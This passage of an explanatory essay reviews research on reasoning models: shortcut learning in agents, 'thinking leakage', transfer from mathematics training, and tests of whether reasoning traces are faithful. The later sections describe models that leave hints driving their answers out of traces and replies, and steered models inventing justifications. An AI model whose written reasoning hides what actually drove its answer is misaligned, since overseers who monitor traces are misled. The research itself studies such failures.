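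Better evidence for a shortcut comes from an experiment in which the researchers trained the model on the trace but not the action in a random 30% of the examples. The model usually did better on unfamiliar tasks as a result. If practice at predicting actions had mainly taught it a general skill, less practice should have made it worse on those tasks.

| Unfamiliar tasks | Qwen3-4B, standard | Qwen3-4B, 30% masked | Qwen3-8B, standard | Qwen3-8B, 30% masked |
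|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| BFCL | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

These scores are from reinforcement learning. After imitation training with the same change, the advantage of writing a trace generally grew in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, but results in BFCL were mixed. Training also no longer made the models less responsive to a substituted trace. This fits the idea that standard training teaches a model to go straight from familiar features of the prompt to an action, and that this habit hurts its performance when the task changes.

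A long prompt makes such a habit easy to learn. If the goal is to put a cool tomato in the microwave and the history shows the agent picking up the tomato, the next action is fairly predictable without much thought. In one such case, the model's trace was mostly about examining the tomato again to check its temperature, which the task didn't require. When the model chose an action, nearly 80% of its attention (the weight it gives to earlier tokens) went to the prompt, partly because the prompt was much longer than the trace.

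On short prompts with mathematics, medical and science questions, however, training did not increase the agreement between direct answers and answers given after a trace. These prompts contain no history that could reveal the answer, and a mathematics problem may need more steps than the model can complete in one pass. The parallel improvement in agents is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a model learns to solve competition problems.

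I think the agents became more competent at answering directly, because they chose better actions on tasks they had not trained on. But this competence was partly tied to familiar kinds of prompts. It is also unclear how much the reasoning traces contributed, since every standard example also taught the model an action. Comparing the agents with copies trained only on the actions would help separate the two effects.

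### Thinking leakage

Many developers train models in no-think mode to get better answers without long reasoning. In the autumn of 2026, researchers in two independent studies found that much of the resulting improvement comes from reasoning the model could already do in thinking mode, an effect they call thinking leakage.

Zhu and colleagues found several signs that Qwen3-8B's no-think mode became more like its thinking mode as its no-think accuracy on AIME rose from 17% to 43%. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" rose from an average of 1.3 to 13 per reply. They also measured how much more probable each reply was under the original model in thinking mode than in no-think mode. By this measure, the trained model's replies looked more like thinking than the original's no-think replies in 94% of comparisons. When both models read identical text, the trained model's activations had moved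 56% of the way from the original's no-think mode to its thinking mode, measured along the direction between them.

The researchers also amplified the change that training had made to the model's weights, multiplying it by up to three. The model then wrote the marker that closes a reasoning block in as many as half of its replies, although no block was open. The marker usually appeared about 91% of the way through the reply, almost exactly where it appears in thinking mode. Accuracy rose to as high as 72%, below the 74% that the original model scored in thinking mode.

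These signs might only accompany the gain, so Zhu and colleagues intervened on the activations directly. They identified eight directions that best separated the two modes in the original model, out of the thousands of dimensions in each layer's activations. While the trained model wrote its reply, the original model read the same text, and a program replaced the trained model's activations along those eight directions with the original's. Everything else stayed as training had left it. The share of the gain that this removed is

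share removed = (trained accuracy − accuracy after the swap) / (trained accuracy − original accuracy)

The accuracies were 41.1% for the trained model, 24.4% after the swap and 18.9% for the original, so the swap removed 16.7 of the 22.2 points gained, or 75%. Swapping the eight directions along which activations vary most removed only 22% of the gain, and swapping eight random directions removed none. The opposite swap, which gave the original model the trained model's values, raised its accuracy to 30.0%, recovering half of the gain. Each figure comes from two attempts at 90 problems, so the percentages are rough, but general damage to the model can't explain why the opposite swap improves accuracy.

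Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, used a simpler intervention on more models. They averaged the activations at one layer in each mode and took the difference between the averages as a single direction. They added this direction to an untrained model in no-think mode, much like steering a base model with a reasoning vector, and reproduced 92–110% of the best gain from training. They then subtracted from trained models exactly as much of this direction as training had added. This removed 42–79% of the gain across nine versions of three models, trained by imitation, reinforcement learning or learning from their own outputs.

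Subtracting the direction also made the models repeat themselves more, which could itself lower accuracy. But 91% of the loss remained when Liu and Honavar counted only replies that ended normally. Two other versions had become less accurate during training and moved away from thinking mode. Reversing that movement made them more accurate, which is hard to explain if the intervention only damages the models.

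The two studies agree less well on the amount. Zhu and colleagues also tried swapping a single direction and removed only 22% of the gain, whereas Liu and Honavar removed about half after reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues defined their direction by comparing the two modes on identical text. Liu and Honavar compared each mode's own writing, so their direction may also reflect what the model was writing about. They also shifted a single layer by a fixed amount, while Zhu and colleagues replaced values at nearly every layer. The share that counts as leakage therefore depends on how one measures it.

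Some of the remaining gain may also be leakage rather than new ability. Liu and Honavar point out that one direction may not capture everything that thinking mode does, so their method could have missed some leakage.

Reinforcement learning produced longer replies even though the reward wasn't based on length. Zhu and colleagues sampled groups of five replies to the same question and found that the correct ones looked slightly more like thinking than the wrong ones. Rewarding correct answers therefore also rewards that style. A single update from these replies moved the model's activations toward thinking mode, but not when the researchers shuffled the rewards among the replies.

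A higher no-think score can thus come from removing a restriction. In Qwen3, no-think mode depends on an empty reasoning block at the end of the prompt, and a small share of the network's attention heads (the parts that draw information from earlier tokens) produce most of the block's effect. When Zhu and colleagues prevented the 5% of heads that attended most to the block from attending to it, the original model's activations moved 78% of the way to thinking mode without any training. The same heads accounted for much of the change that reinforcement learning had made.

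These experiments also don't show whether training improved the model's direct answers. When Zhu and colleagues removed most of the gain, the average reply also shrank from 7,000 tokens to 4,200, which left the model less space to work through the problem. To find out, researchers would have to make both versions of the model begin their replies with the answer, as Liu and colleagues did with their agents.

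## Whether the gain carries over to other tasks

Training on mathematics should also help with planning or legal questions if it teaches a general skill, but not if it only teaches what a mathematics answer looks like. Even so, a gain on those questions is hard to interpret because habits and formats can carry over too.

If training on mathematics teaches a model to reread the question before it finishes, the model will also catch some of its mistakes on legal questions, even though it has learned nothing about law. This gain is real, but the model may already have reread questions sometimes, so the gain fits the view that training selects existing habits as well as the view that it builds new ones.

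Learning the expected answer format can also raise scores. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples and then tested it on MATH-500. The base model scored only 13%, largely because it didn't give its answers in the format the scoring program expected. Imitation training raised the score to 55%, and reinforcement learning to 65%. The paper credits the transfer to reinforcement learning because imitation had already taught the model the answer format.

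### Measuring transfer from mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models on three groups of tasks. One group was mathematics, another was other kinds of reasoning, such as programming, science and planning, and the third was tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage. For each group, they averaged the model's relative gains over its starting point, then calculated

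transferability index = 100 × (average relative gain on the other group) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

An index of 50 means scores on the other tasks rose by half as large a percentage as mathematics scores. A negative index means scores on the other tasks fell.

On tasks that need little reasoning, the index was negative for all nine imitation-trained models in the comparison and positive for five of the six trained with reinforcement learning. But seven of the nine imitation-trained models started from versions already trained to follow instructions, while all six reinforcement-trained models started from base models, which had less of that ability to lose.

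Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy to imitate correct reasoning traces generated by the larger Qwen3-32B, and another with reinforcement learning on the same problems.

| Test | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
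| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
| Spotting false answers (HaluEval) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

The two copies improved by similar amounts on the mathematics, science and planning tests. On the other four tests, the copy trained by imitation got worse, while the other copy improved or stayed about the same.

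The index makes the gains from reinforcement learning look broader than they were. It was 29.3 on tasks that need little reasoning, but nearly 90% of that comes from CoQA, where a rise from 10.0% to 28.2% counts as a relative gain of 182%. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5. On these tasks, the copy trained with reinforcement learning mostly kept the abilities it had rather than gaining new ones.

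### Why imitation changes more

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses and can leave most of its writing unchanged, whereas imitation pushes every token toward another model's wording.

Huan and colleagues compared the trained models' token choices with those the base model would have preferred. One prompt asked for an email telling a boss that the writer was quitting, with a title in double angle brackets. The base model would have ranked only 14 tokens differently in the response from the copy trained with reinforcement learning, compared with 158 in the response from the imitation-trained copy. Those 158 included many repetitions of "Wait" and words such as "check" and "Hmm", showing that a habit of checking had spread from mathematics to a task with little to check.

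We would expect this if imitation teaches a writing style that carries over to more tasks than the benefit does. But the same copy also gained 13 points on science questions, so it had learned more than a style.

### The same problems, a different model

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a model that already follows instructions, on the same mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics with reinforcement learning, but on 8 of 14 tests outside mathematics, one model's score rose and the other's fell.

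| Test | Qwen: before and after | Gemma: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.5%, 87.4% | 80.9%, 82.9% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3%, 66.1% | 69.3%, 65.0% |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.4%, 47.3% | 38.1%, 35.9% |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0%, 63.5% | 76.5%, 68.1% |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9%, 22.7% | 43.3%, 52.6% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2%, 59.6% | 69.3%, 68.1% |
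| Refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 29.4%, 21.0% | 27.3%, 25.6% |

Some of the eight disagreements are too small to matter, and Gemma is a weak test of transfer because it gained only 2 points on MATH-500. Even so, it lost 8 points on MC-TACO, more than it gained on any mathematics test. A rise in mathematics scores is therefore a poor predictor of changes on other tasks.

The Qwen results also differ from those of Huan and colleagues, who started from the same model. In their experiment, reinforcement learning slightly improved instruction following and raised the HaluEval score by 5 points, but in the newer one both scores fell by almost 7 points. The starting model scored 10.7% on ACPBench in Huan and colleagues' study and 54.3% in the newer one. Most of the 55-point gain in planning that Huan and colleagues found may therefore depend on how they ran the test.

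Cheng and colleagues looked at individual failures to see what the trained model had lost. In one ToolUse problem, the task is to get five facts about axolotls. The untrained Qwen made a single correct request to the tool and stopped. The trained version made the same correct request, but then asked for the tool's output, simulated more of the exchange and repeated its requests, so the scoring program marked it wrong. The trained model could still choose the right tool, but it had learned to keep generating text after making the request.

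A HaluEval failure was more serious. Both models read that *Arthur's Magazine* dated from 1844 and had to judge a proposed answer that *First for Women* was the older magazine. The untrained model correctly flagged the answer as false. The trained model accepted it in the right format, so its error was in judgment.

### Lost ability or lost format

Imitation training again did more damage. Gemma's scores fell on all 14 tests outside mathematics, and Qwen's fell on 10 of them. But some of the scores are too low to be explained by lost knowledge alone. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing should get about half of them right, yet both imitation-trained models scored zero.

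In two of the tests, the researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to the answer choices instead of having it write anything, so its writing habits matter much less.

| Test | What the researchers score | Qwen: before and after imitation | Gemma: before and after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Written answer | 35.8%, 0.0% | 61.2%, 0.0% |
| Science | Written answer | 42.2%, 0.0% | 36.7%, 0.0% |
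| HEAD-QA (medical exams) | Probabilities | 36.1%, 36.4% | 39.2%, 34.3% |
| MC-TACO | Probabilities | 50.0%, 66.7% | 76.5%, 67.4% |

On these two tests, Qwen lost nothing and Gemma lost between 5 and 9 points. The tests cover different material, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the apparent forgetting was a change in presentation. The models may have kept reasoning when they should have answered. Such a model would still be useless for yes-or-no questions, but a little more training on short answers might fix it. Lost knowledge would be harder to restore.

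The traces came from a larger Qwen model. This may explain why training hurt Gemma more than the smaller Qwen model, whose writing had to change less to match the traces.

### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

Cheng and colleagues explain gains and losses together with a model of reasoning in two stages. Given a problem, the language model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Its accuracy is

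accuracy = sum over strategies of (chance of choosing the strategy × chance that it then gives the right answer)

Reinforcement learning makes the strategies that work on the training problems more likely. To the extent that the language model represents a new problem similarly, it becomes more likely to choose them there too. With one kind of training problem and two strategies, the rule is

new odds = old odds × (change in odds on the training problems)^c

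where c measures how similar the new problem looks to the training problems. If c is 0, nothing carries over, and if c is 1, the whole change does.

Suppose the strategies are deriving a formula and listing every case. The training problems have too many cases to list, so only the formula works. One new task is a counting problem of the same kind. The other is a scheduling puzzle with no formula but few enough cases to list. Before training, the model tries the formula on 40% of attempts at each new task and lists cases on the other 60%. It succeeds 80% of the time when it chooses the right strategy and never otherwise. Both tasks look just like the training problems, so c is 1.

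Suppose training raises the formula's share on the training problems from 50% to 90%, which multiplies its odds by 9. On the new tasks, the same factor raises its odds from 40/60 to 6, a share of 86%. Accuracy is then 0.86 × 0.8, or 69%, on the counting problem and 0.14 × 0.8, or 11%, on the scheduling puzzle.

| Formula's share on training problems | Counting problem | Scheduling puzzle |
|---|---|---|
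| 50% (before training) | 32% | 48% |
| 90% | 69% | 11% |
| 99% | 79% | 1% |

After training, the model can list cases as well as it could before, but it has almost stopped doing so on a puzzle that requires it.

In this theory, reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems and preserves their relative likelihoods in the base model. Imitation strengthens only the strategies the teacher demonstrated, so it can suppress more of the strategies that other tasks need.

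The theory assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it can't be evidence that training never creates new ones. It also assumes that the model's internal representation of each problem stays fixed, which is not true of the models in the experiments. But it does show that a mixture of gains and losses can occur without the model learning or forgetting how to do anything.

### Fewer strategies, and some different ones

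To test whether reinforcement learning changes which strategies a model uses, Cheng and colleagues collected 16 responses per question from Qwen before and after training, on 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming. GPT-5.6-Luna described the strategy in each response and grouped responses that used the same one, without being shown which version had produced them. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three strategies and the trained model used only one of them, binary search, in all 16 responses.

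Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that did not appear in any of the 16 base responses to the same question. The base model may still use these strategies occasionally. If it uses a strategy 5% of the time, 16 samples will miss it about 44% of the time. Some responses in a second batch of 16 from the base model would also use strategies missing from the first, and knowing what percentage did would make the 12.7% easier to interpret.

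The same reasoning explains how coverage can rise or fall. At 1,024 tries, coverage fell in five of six comparisons on mathematics, much as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle about moving boxes to their targets, training on mathematics alone raised Qwen's coverage from 34.0% to 51.0% and Gemma's from 16% to 30%, though Gemma's accuracy on a single try fell from 9.1% to 7.3%.

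BoxNet was hard for both models to begin with, and making a rare strategy more common helps most on hard tasks. Suppose a third task in the example above needs the formula, but the model tries it only once in 1,000 attempts. If the formula works 80% of the time it is tried, the model would solve the task within 64 attempts about 5% of the time. The strongest training in the table multiplies the formula's odds by 99. The model would then try the formula on 9% of attempts, which would raise coverage at 64 attempts to about 99% without the model learning a new strategy.

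Training can also make a model worse at a problem it could sometimes solve before. One programming problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. Comparing every pair takes about 5 billion steps, which is too slow, but sorting the list first makes the program fast enough. The base model solved the problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming together, the model failed all 1,024 attempts because every program it wrote exceeded the time limit. On another problem, about switching on lamps, the trained model succeeded 74 times and the base model never did.

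The results on AIME are much less certain, because each year has only 30 problems. Qwen's coverage fell from 27 problems to 25 on the 2024 set and rose from 23 to 25 on the 2025 set, but neither change is statistically significant. The fall depends on two problems, one that the base model had solved three times in 1,024 tries and another that it had solved once.

### Which subjects help which

Transfer can also be tested from subjects other than mathematics. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train each copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects, then tested it on all four. One subject was logic, with problems about islands where some people always tell the truth and others always lie. The table gives each copy's gain in percentage points.

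| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on puzzles about liars and truth-tellers improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. The model is unlikely to have learned algebra from these puzzles. Yang and colleagues suggest, in line with the selection view, that pretraining had included a great deal of mathematics and that training on any subject activated what the model had learned from it. They suppose that logic and puzzles were rarer in pretraining, so the model had to learn them from problems of the same kind.

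The gains in science may come entirely from the copies answering in the right format more often. GPQA offers four choices, so guessing would score 25%, but the copies started at 8–11%. They must often have failed to give a usable answer. After training on mathematics or logic, they still scored only about 20%.

The order of training also matters. A copy trained on mathematics and then science scored 83% in mathematics and 41% in science, while one trained in the opposite order scored 78% in mathematics and 25% in science. The later training on mathematics had brought its science score back down to the level of guessing.

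Other work also finds that transfer is uneven, but the results conflict on its direction. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) reports that transfer patterns differ markedly depending on the training subject. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), mathematics was the best subject to train on and the hardest to improve by training on other subjects, which had a neutral or negative effect on it. This is nearly the reverse of what Yang and colleagues found for mathematics. Some of the difference may arise because the newer paper calculates guaranteed minimum accuracies instead of ordinary test scores, and more may come from the starting models' earlier training.

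### Changing the question

Transfer can also fail within a single task. A model that correctly answers a question about a passage on the Apollo program may have reasoned from the passage or relied on what it already knew. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by rewriting 100 Wikipedia introductions with invented names, dates and numbers. The rewrites kept each passage's structure, so that, for example, the parts of a total still added up and events stayed in order. Each passage came with 12 questions, some requiring arithmetic, working with dates or other inferences.

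One version of Olmo-3-7B was trained to write reasoning traces and another to answer without them. On questions that required reasoning, the reasoning version scored 15.0 points higher with real passages and 12.6 points higher with invented ones. Its accuracy therefore fell 2.4 points more than the other version's when the material was unfamiliar.

About 84% of the advantage remained when invented facts replaced the real ones, so most of it can't come from better recall of the real facts. When the reasoning version got an invented question wrong, it gave the answer to the original question only 1% of the time. Familiar material must therefore help less directly, perhaps by making a passage easier to follow. The two versions also differ in other parts of their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning traces.

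Longer reasoning didn't remove the penalty either. GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort, did better at medium effort than at low effort on both kinds of passage, then slightly worse at high effort, but the gap between real and invented passages remained at every setting.

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, reached a more favorable result with questions about what people believe. In a typical test, someone moves an object while its owner is away, and the model has to say where the owner will look for it. Claude answered the standard versions perfectly with its thinking mode on or off. On 14 altered questions, which the researchers wrote so that they could not have been in the training data, it scored 71% with thinking and 50% without.

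In one altered story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes "nike shoes" on it himself. Without explicit reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer to toys. Claude could evidently work out the right answer, but not reliably. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more robust without giving them new ways to reason about minds.

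The evidence for this is thin. There were only fourteen questions, and Claude with thinking turned off is not a base model, since it has been through the same training. The comparison therefore shows the effect of writing out reasoning, but little about what training added. Thinking also didn't always help. In one story, someone moves a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase, where its owner will see it on returning. Every model failed this question. In its reasoning, Claude called it "a classic false belief task" and gave the answer that would have been right if the flower had been hidden.

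### When the steps themselves are new

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, analyze mathematically when imitation training on written steps should help with unfamiliar tasks. Leaving out terms that shrink as the training set grows, their result is

error on the task ≤ constant × (sum of the errors on each step + sum of the mismatches)

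A mismatch measures how far the error on a step could differ between the training data and the new task. The constant depends on the number of tokens in each step, but not on the number of steps. If the new task only rearranges familiar steps, the mismatches are zero and the total error is small when the error on each step is small, but the bound may guarantee nothing for unfamiliar steps.

The experiment used five types of operation on strings of symbols, such as reversing a string or removing repeats. Qwen3-4B trained on written solutions to problems with three operations, then solved 79% of problems with nine. A copy that trained and answered without written steps solved 5%, but this comparison again doesn't separate the effect of training on steps from the effect of writing them during the test.

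Even here, the longer problems involved more than rearranging familiar steps. The model solved 99.3% of problems with three operations. If each step had stayed as reliable, it would have solved about 98% of those with nine, but it solved only 79%. This suggests that the steps differed somewhat from those in training. A likely source of the difference is the list of remaining operations that the model copies out at each step, which is longer than any in its training.

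A mathematics problem and a legal question share far fewer steps than two problems about strings do. The skills that can carry over between mathematics and law are mostly general, such as checking a result or settling on one approach, and whether they help depends on the task.

Transfer in people is limited too. Sweller and Cooper's students improved only on algebra problems with the same structure as their examples. Explaining helped students adapt to new kinds of problems, but those were still in mathematics. None of those experiments tested whether studying mathematics made students worse at unrelated tasks, as training on mathematics did for some of these models.

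## Whether the answer depends on the written steps

If a model works out its answer in the reasoning trace, cutting the trace short or changing a step should change the answer. Two groups developed tests of this dependence in 2023. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut and altered the traces. Miles Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues in the prompt and checked whether the trace mentioned them. Both groups used models that were prompted to reason, but researchers have since run the same tests on models trained to reason.

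### Stopping early and inserting errors

Lanham and colleagues had a 175-billion-parameter model reason through eight sets of multiple-choice questions, usually in about four sentences. They then cut each trace short after the first sentence, the second, and so on, and asked the model for its answer each time. If the model gave the same answer wherever they cut, it didn't need the rest of the trace.

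In a second test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population owned a TV and 24% of those owned at least four, so 7.2% of the population owned at least four. After the rewrite changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the choices, so it picked 4.67%.

The table shows roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the position of the cut or error.

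| Questions | Changed by cutting | Changed by an error | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| Finishing a description (HellaSwag) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

The trace often changed the answers to logic questions, but it made them only 1 point more accurate. An answer can therefore depend on the trace even when the trace doesn't help.

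A model that ignores an inserted error may already know the right answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) points out that we would probably want the model to give that answer, even though the test would count its reasoning as unfaithful. Larger models may have seemed less faithful for the same reason. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, reasoning changed the answer less often when the sums were easier or the model was larger. All these models came from one family, and *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) examines whether other families follow the same pattern.

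### Hints that the trace leaves out

Turpin and colleagues found that a cue such as an expert's suggested answer could change a model's choice, while the model gave other reasons in its trace. Passersby who chose stockings by position also gave other reasons for their choice. But a trace can omit what led to the answer and still be necessary for reaching it, as with the colleague's remark in the pen problem.

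In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young ran a similar test on 12 open models with 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and Young counted only the 10,276 cases in which the model switched to that answer.

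The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the earlier study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Classifying the same traces differently gave an overall rate of 82.6%, so none of these percentages should be read as a fixed property of a model.

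Models acknowledged some hints more often than others. They acknowledged a leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and a hint that they had given the same answer before only 35.5% of the time.

Someone who sees only a model's final reply will usually not learn about the hint. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment, though a reply that summarizes the reasons for an answer could also leave it out for brevity.

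*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead the model to examine option B first, find an argument for B, and rely on that argument. The trace would give the argument accurately but leave out the hint. It would fail the hint test, which is therefore stricter than a test of whether the written argument affected the answer.

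### Reading the answer before the text gives it

A model may also settle on an answer long before writing it down. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, using three methods to predict the model's final choice from the first part of its trace. They read the model's activations with a probe, stopped the model and forced it to answer, and used a separate language model as a monitor, which read only the text and decided whether it pointed to an answer yet.

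On MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start, and the monitor matched them only later. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the gap by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose at successive points in the trace. A gap near zero means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model reached it.

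| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On an MMLU question about what people meant by the term "New World Order", the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer with more than 90% confidence before the trace began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

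The name goes beyond what they measured. A student who is 90% sure of an answer may still check the other options, and her notes would look much the same. But the results do show that a model's trace can be mostly unnecessary on easy questions and necessary on hard ones, so testing only one kind can be misleading. The contrast is much clearer for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS.

Boppana and colleagues also asked whether moments such as backtracking reflect real changes in the model's belief. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence in DeepSeek-R1's final answer never fell below 90%. These traces had about 2 such moments per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. In one of the other traces, the model was leaning toward an answer based on Python 2 before it noted that the question was about Python 3. The probe's prediction changed at about the same point.

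Backtracking is therefore more common when the model is unsure, but Boppana and colleagues overstate this when they say that it occurs almost exclusively in traces with large shifts in belief. They also found no consistent timing between written reconsideration and shifts in the probe's prediction. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in writing soon after such a shift, but this pattern did not appear on GPQA. In GPT-OSS, the written change tended to come first.

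### Changing an answer through the activations

Cox and colleagues tested whether an answer that seems fixed before the trace begins can be changed. They prompted five models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, to reason about yes-or-no questions, and used probes to predict each model's answer from its activations just before the first word of the trace. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would give 50%. The probes usually scored above 90%, but only 69–88% on logical deduction, where writing a trace improved accuracy most.

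The researchers then steered the models by adding the direction that separates "yes" from "no" to their activations. This often reversed the answer, more often than equally large changes in unrelated directions did. Sometimes the written steps changed to match the new answer. One model supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, much as people praised features of a face they hadn't chosen. In other cases, the steps stayed true but the conclusion no longer followed from them.

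These results show that the direction affects the answer, but not that the answer was fixed before the model wrote its trace, because the steering continued during the writing. The five models also had no special training in reasoning. Steering rarely reversed the answer in a reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tested separately.

They also found that a model may follow a trace it doesn't need. On questions about anachronisms, replacing the trace with dots changed at most 20% of answers, but replacing it with a trace that argued for the wrong answer changed more than half in every model. If researchers had only inserted errors, they might have concluded that the model needed its trace.

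### A first guess or a plan

An answer that a probe can read early may be only a rough guess. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes on 12 tasks, using Qwen3-32B and a smaller model that they had trained with outcome-based reinforcement learning. In one task, a form of parity, the model counts how often a digit appears and decides whether the total is odd or even. One step before the end of the smaller model's count, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 51%, no better than guessing. After the last step, this rose to 97%, so the model reached the answer by counting in the trace.

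On common-sense and general-knowledge questions, the probe could often read the answer from the first few tokens. But on almost every task, the answers it read that early were less accurate than those the model gave when it had to answer directly. If the model had already worked out a complete plan, the early answers should have been more accurate.

Xu and colleagues also tried to predict the length of the trace from its beginning, which should be possible if the model has planned its steps. The predictions were mostly poor, and they worked for parity only because a longer list of digits takes longer to count. Ye and colleagues found that the activations of their small arithmetic model indicated which quantities it would need. The two findings are compatible because a model can identify what to calculate without having the results.

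Even a rough guess can help decide when to reason. Xu and colleagues had Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning trace when the early signal showed high enough confidence. The model skipped the trace on 16.2% of the commonsense questions and none of the parity problems, with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Where the answer settles

If the trace is necessary at first and idle later, there should be a point where it stops mattering. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for this point by stopping three models after every sentence and forcing an answer. If p_i is the model's confidence in its answer after sentence i, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase,

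p_i − p_(i−1)

The increase is usually abrupt. In GPT-OSS-20B's traces on MATH-500, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Before the boundary, the model sometimes assigned high confidence to one or more wrong answers, then switched away from them. Traces in which this happened were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer.

The boundary came 13–23% of the way through the trace for Google's Gemma 4 and 43–68% for GPT-OSS-20B. Scalena and colleagues conclude that its position depends more on the model than on the difficulty of the task. This seems to conflict with Boppana and colleagues' findings. But Scalena and colleagues excluded problems that the model solved without a trace, which probably removed most of the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues found the largest gap.

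To check that the later text was idle, they altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on AIME problems, adding or subtracting up to 5.

| Share of numbers altered | Same answer when altered before the boundary | Same answer when altered after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text before the boundary clearly mattered more, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. When the researchers altered the earlier numbers, they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no later checks that might have caught the errors. Altering half of the numbers in the later text still changed 28% of the answers.

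Scalena and colleagues then trained a probe to detect the boundary and stop the model there. They say this can shorten traces by up to 55% with negligible effect on performance, but the accuracy figures they discuss are for smaller reductions. On MATH-500, cutting 39% of the trace kept 89% of the model's accuracy, and cutting 26% kept 98%. On a set of logic puzzles, cutting only 6% lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%. Boppana and colleagues did better with DeepSeek-R1, keeping 97% of its accuracy while cutting 68% of the tokens on MMLU and 50% on GPQA. A good deal of the text may therefore come after the model has reached its answer, even on hard questions.

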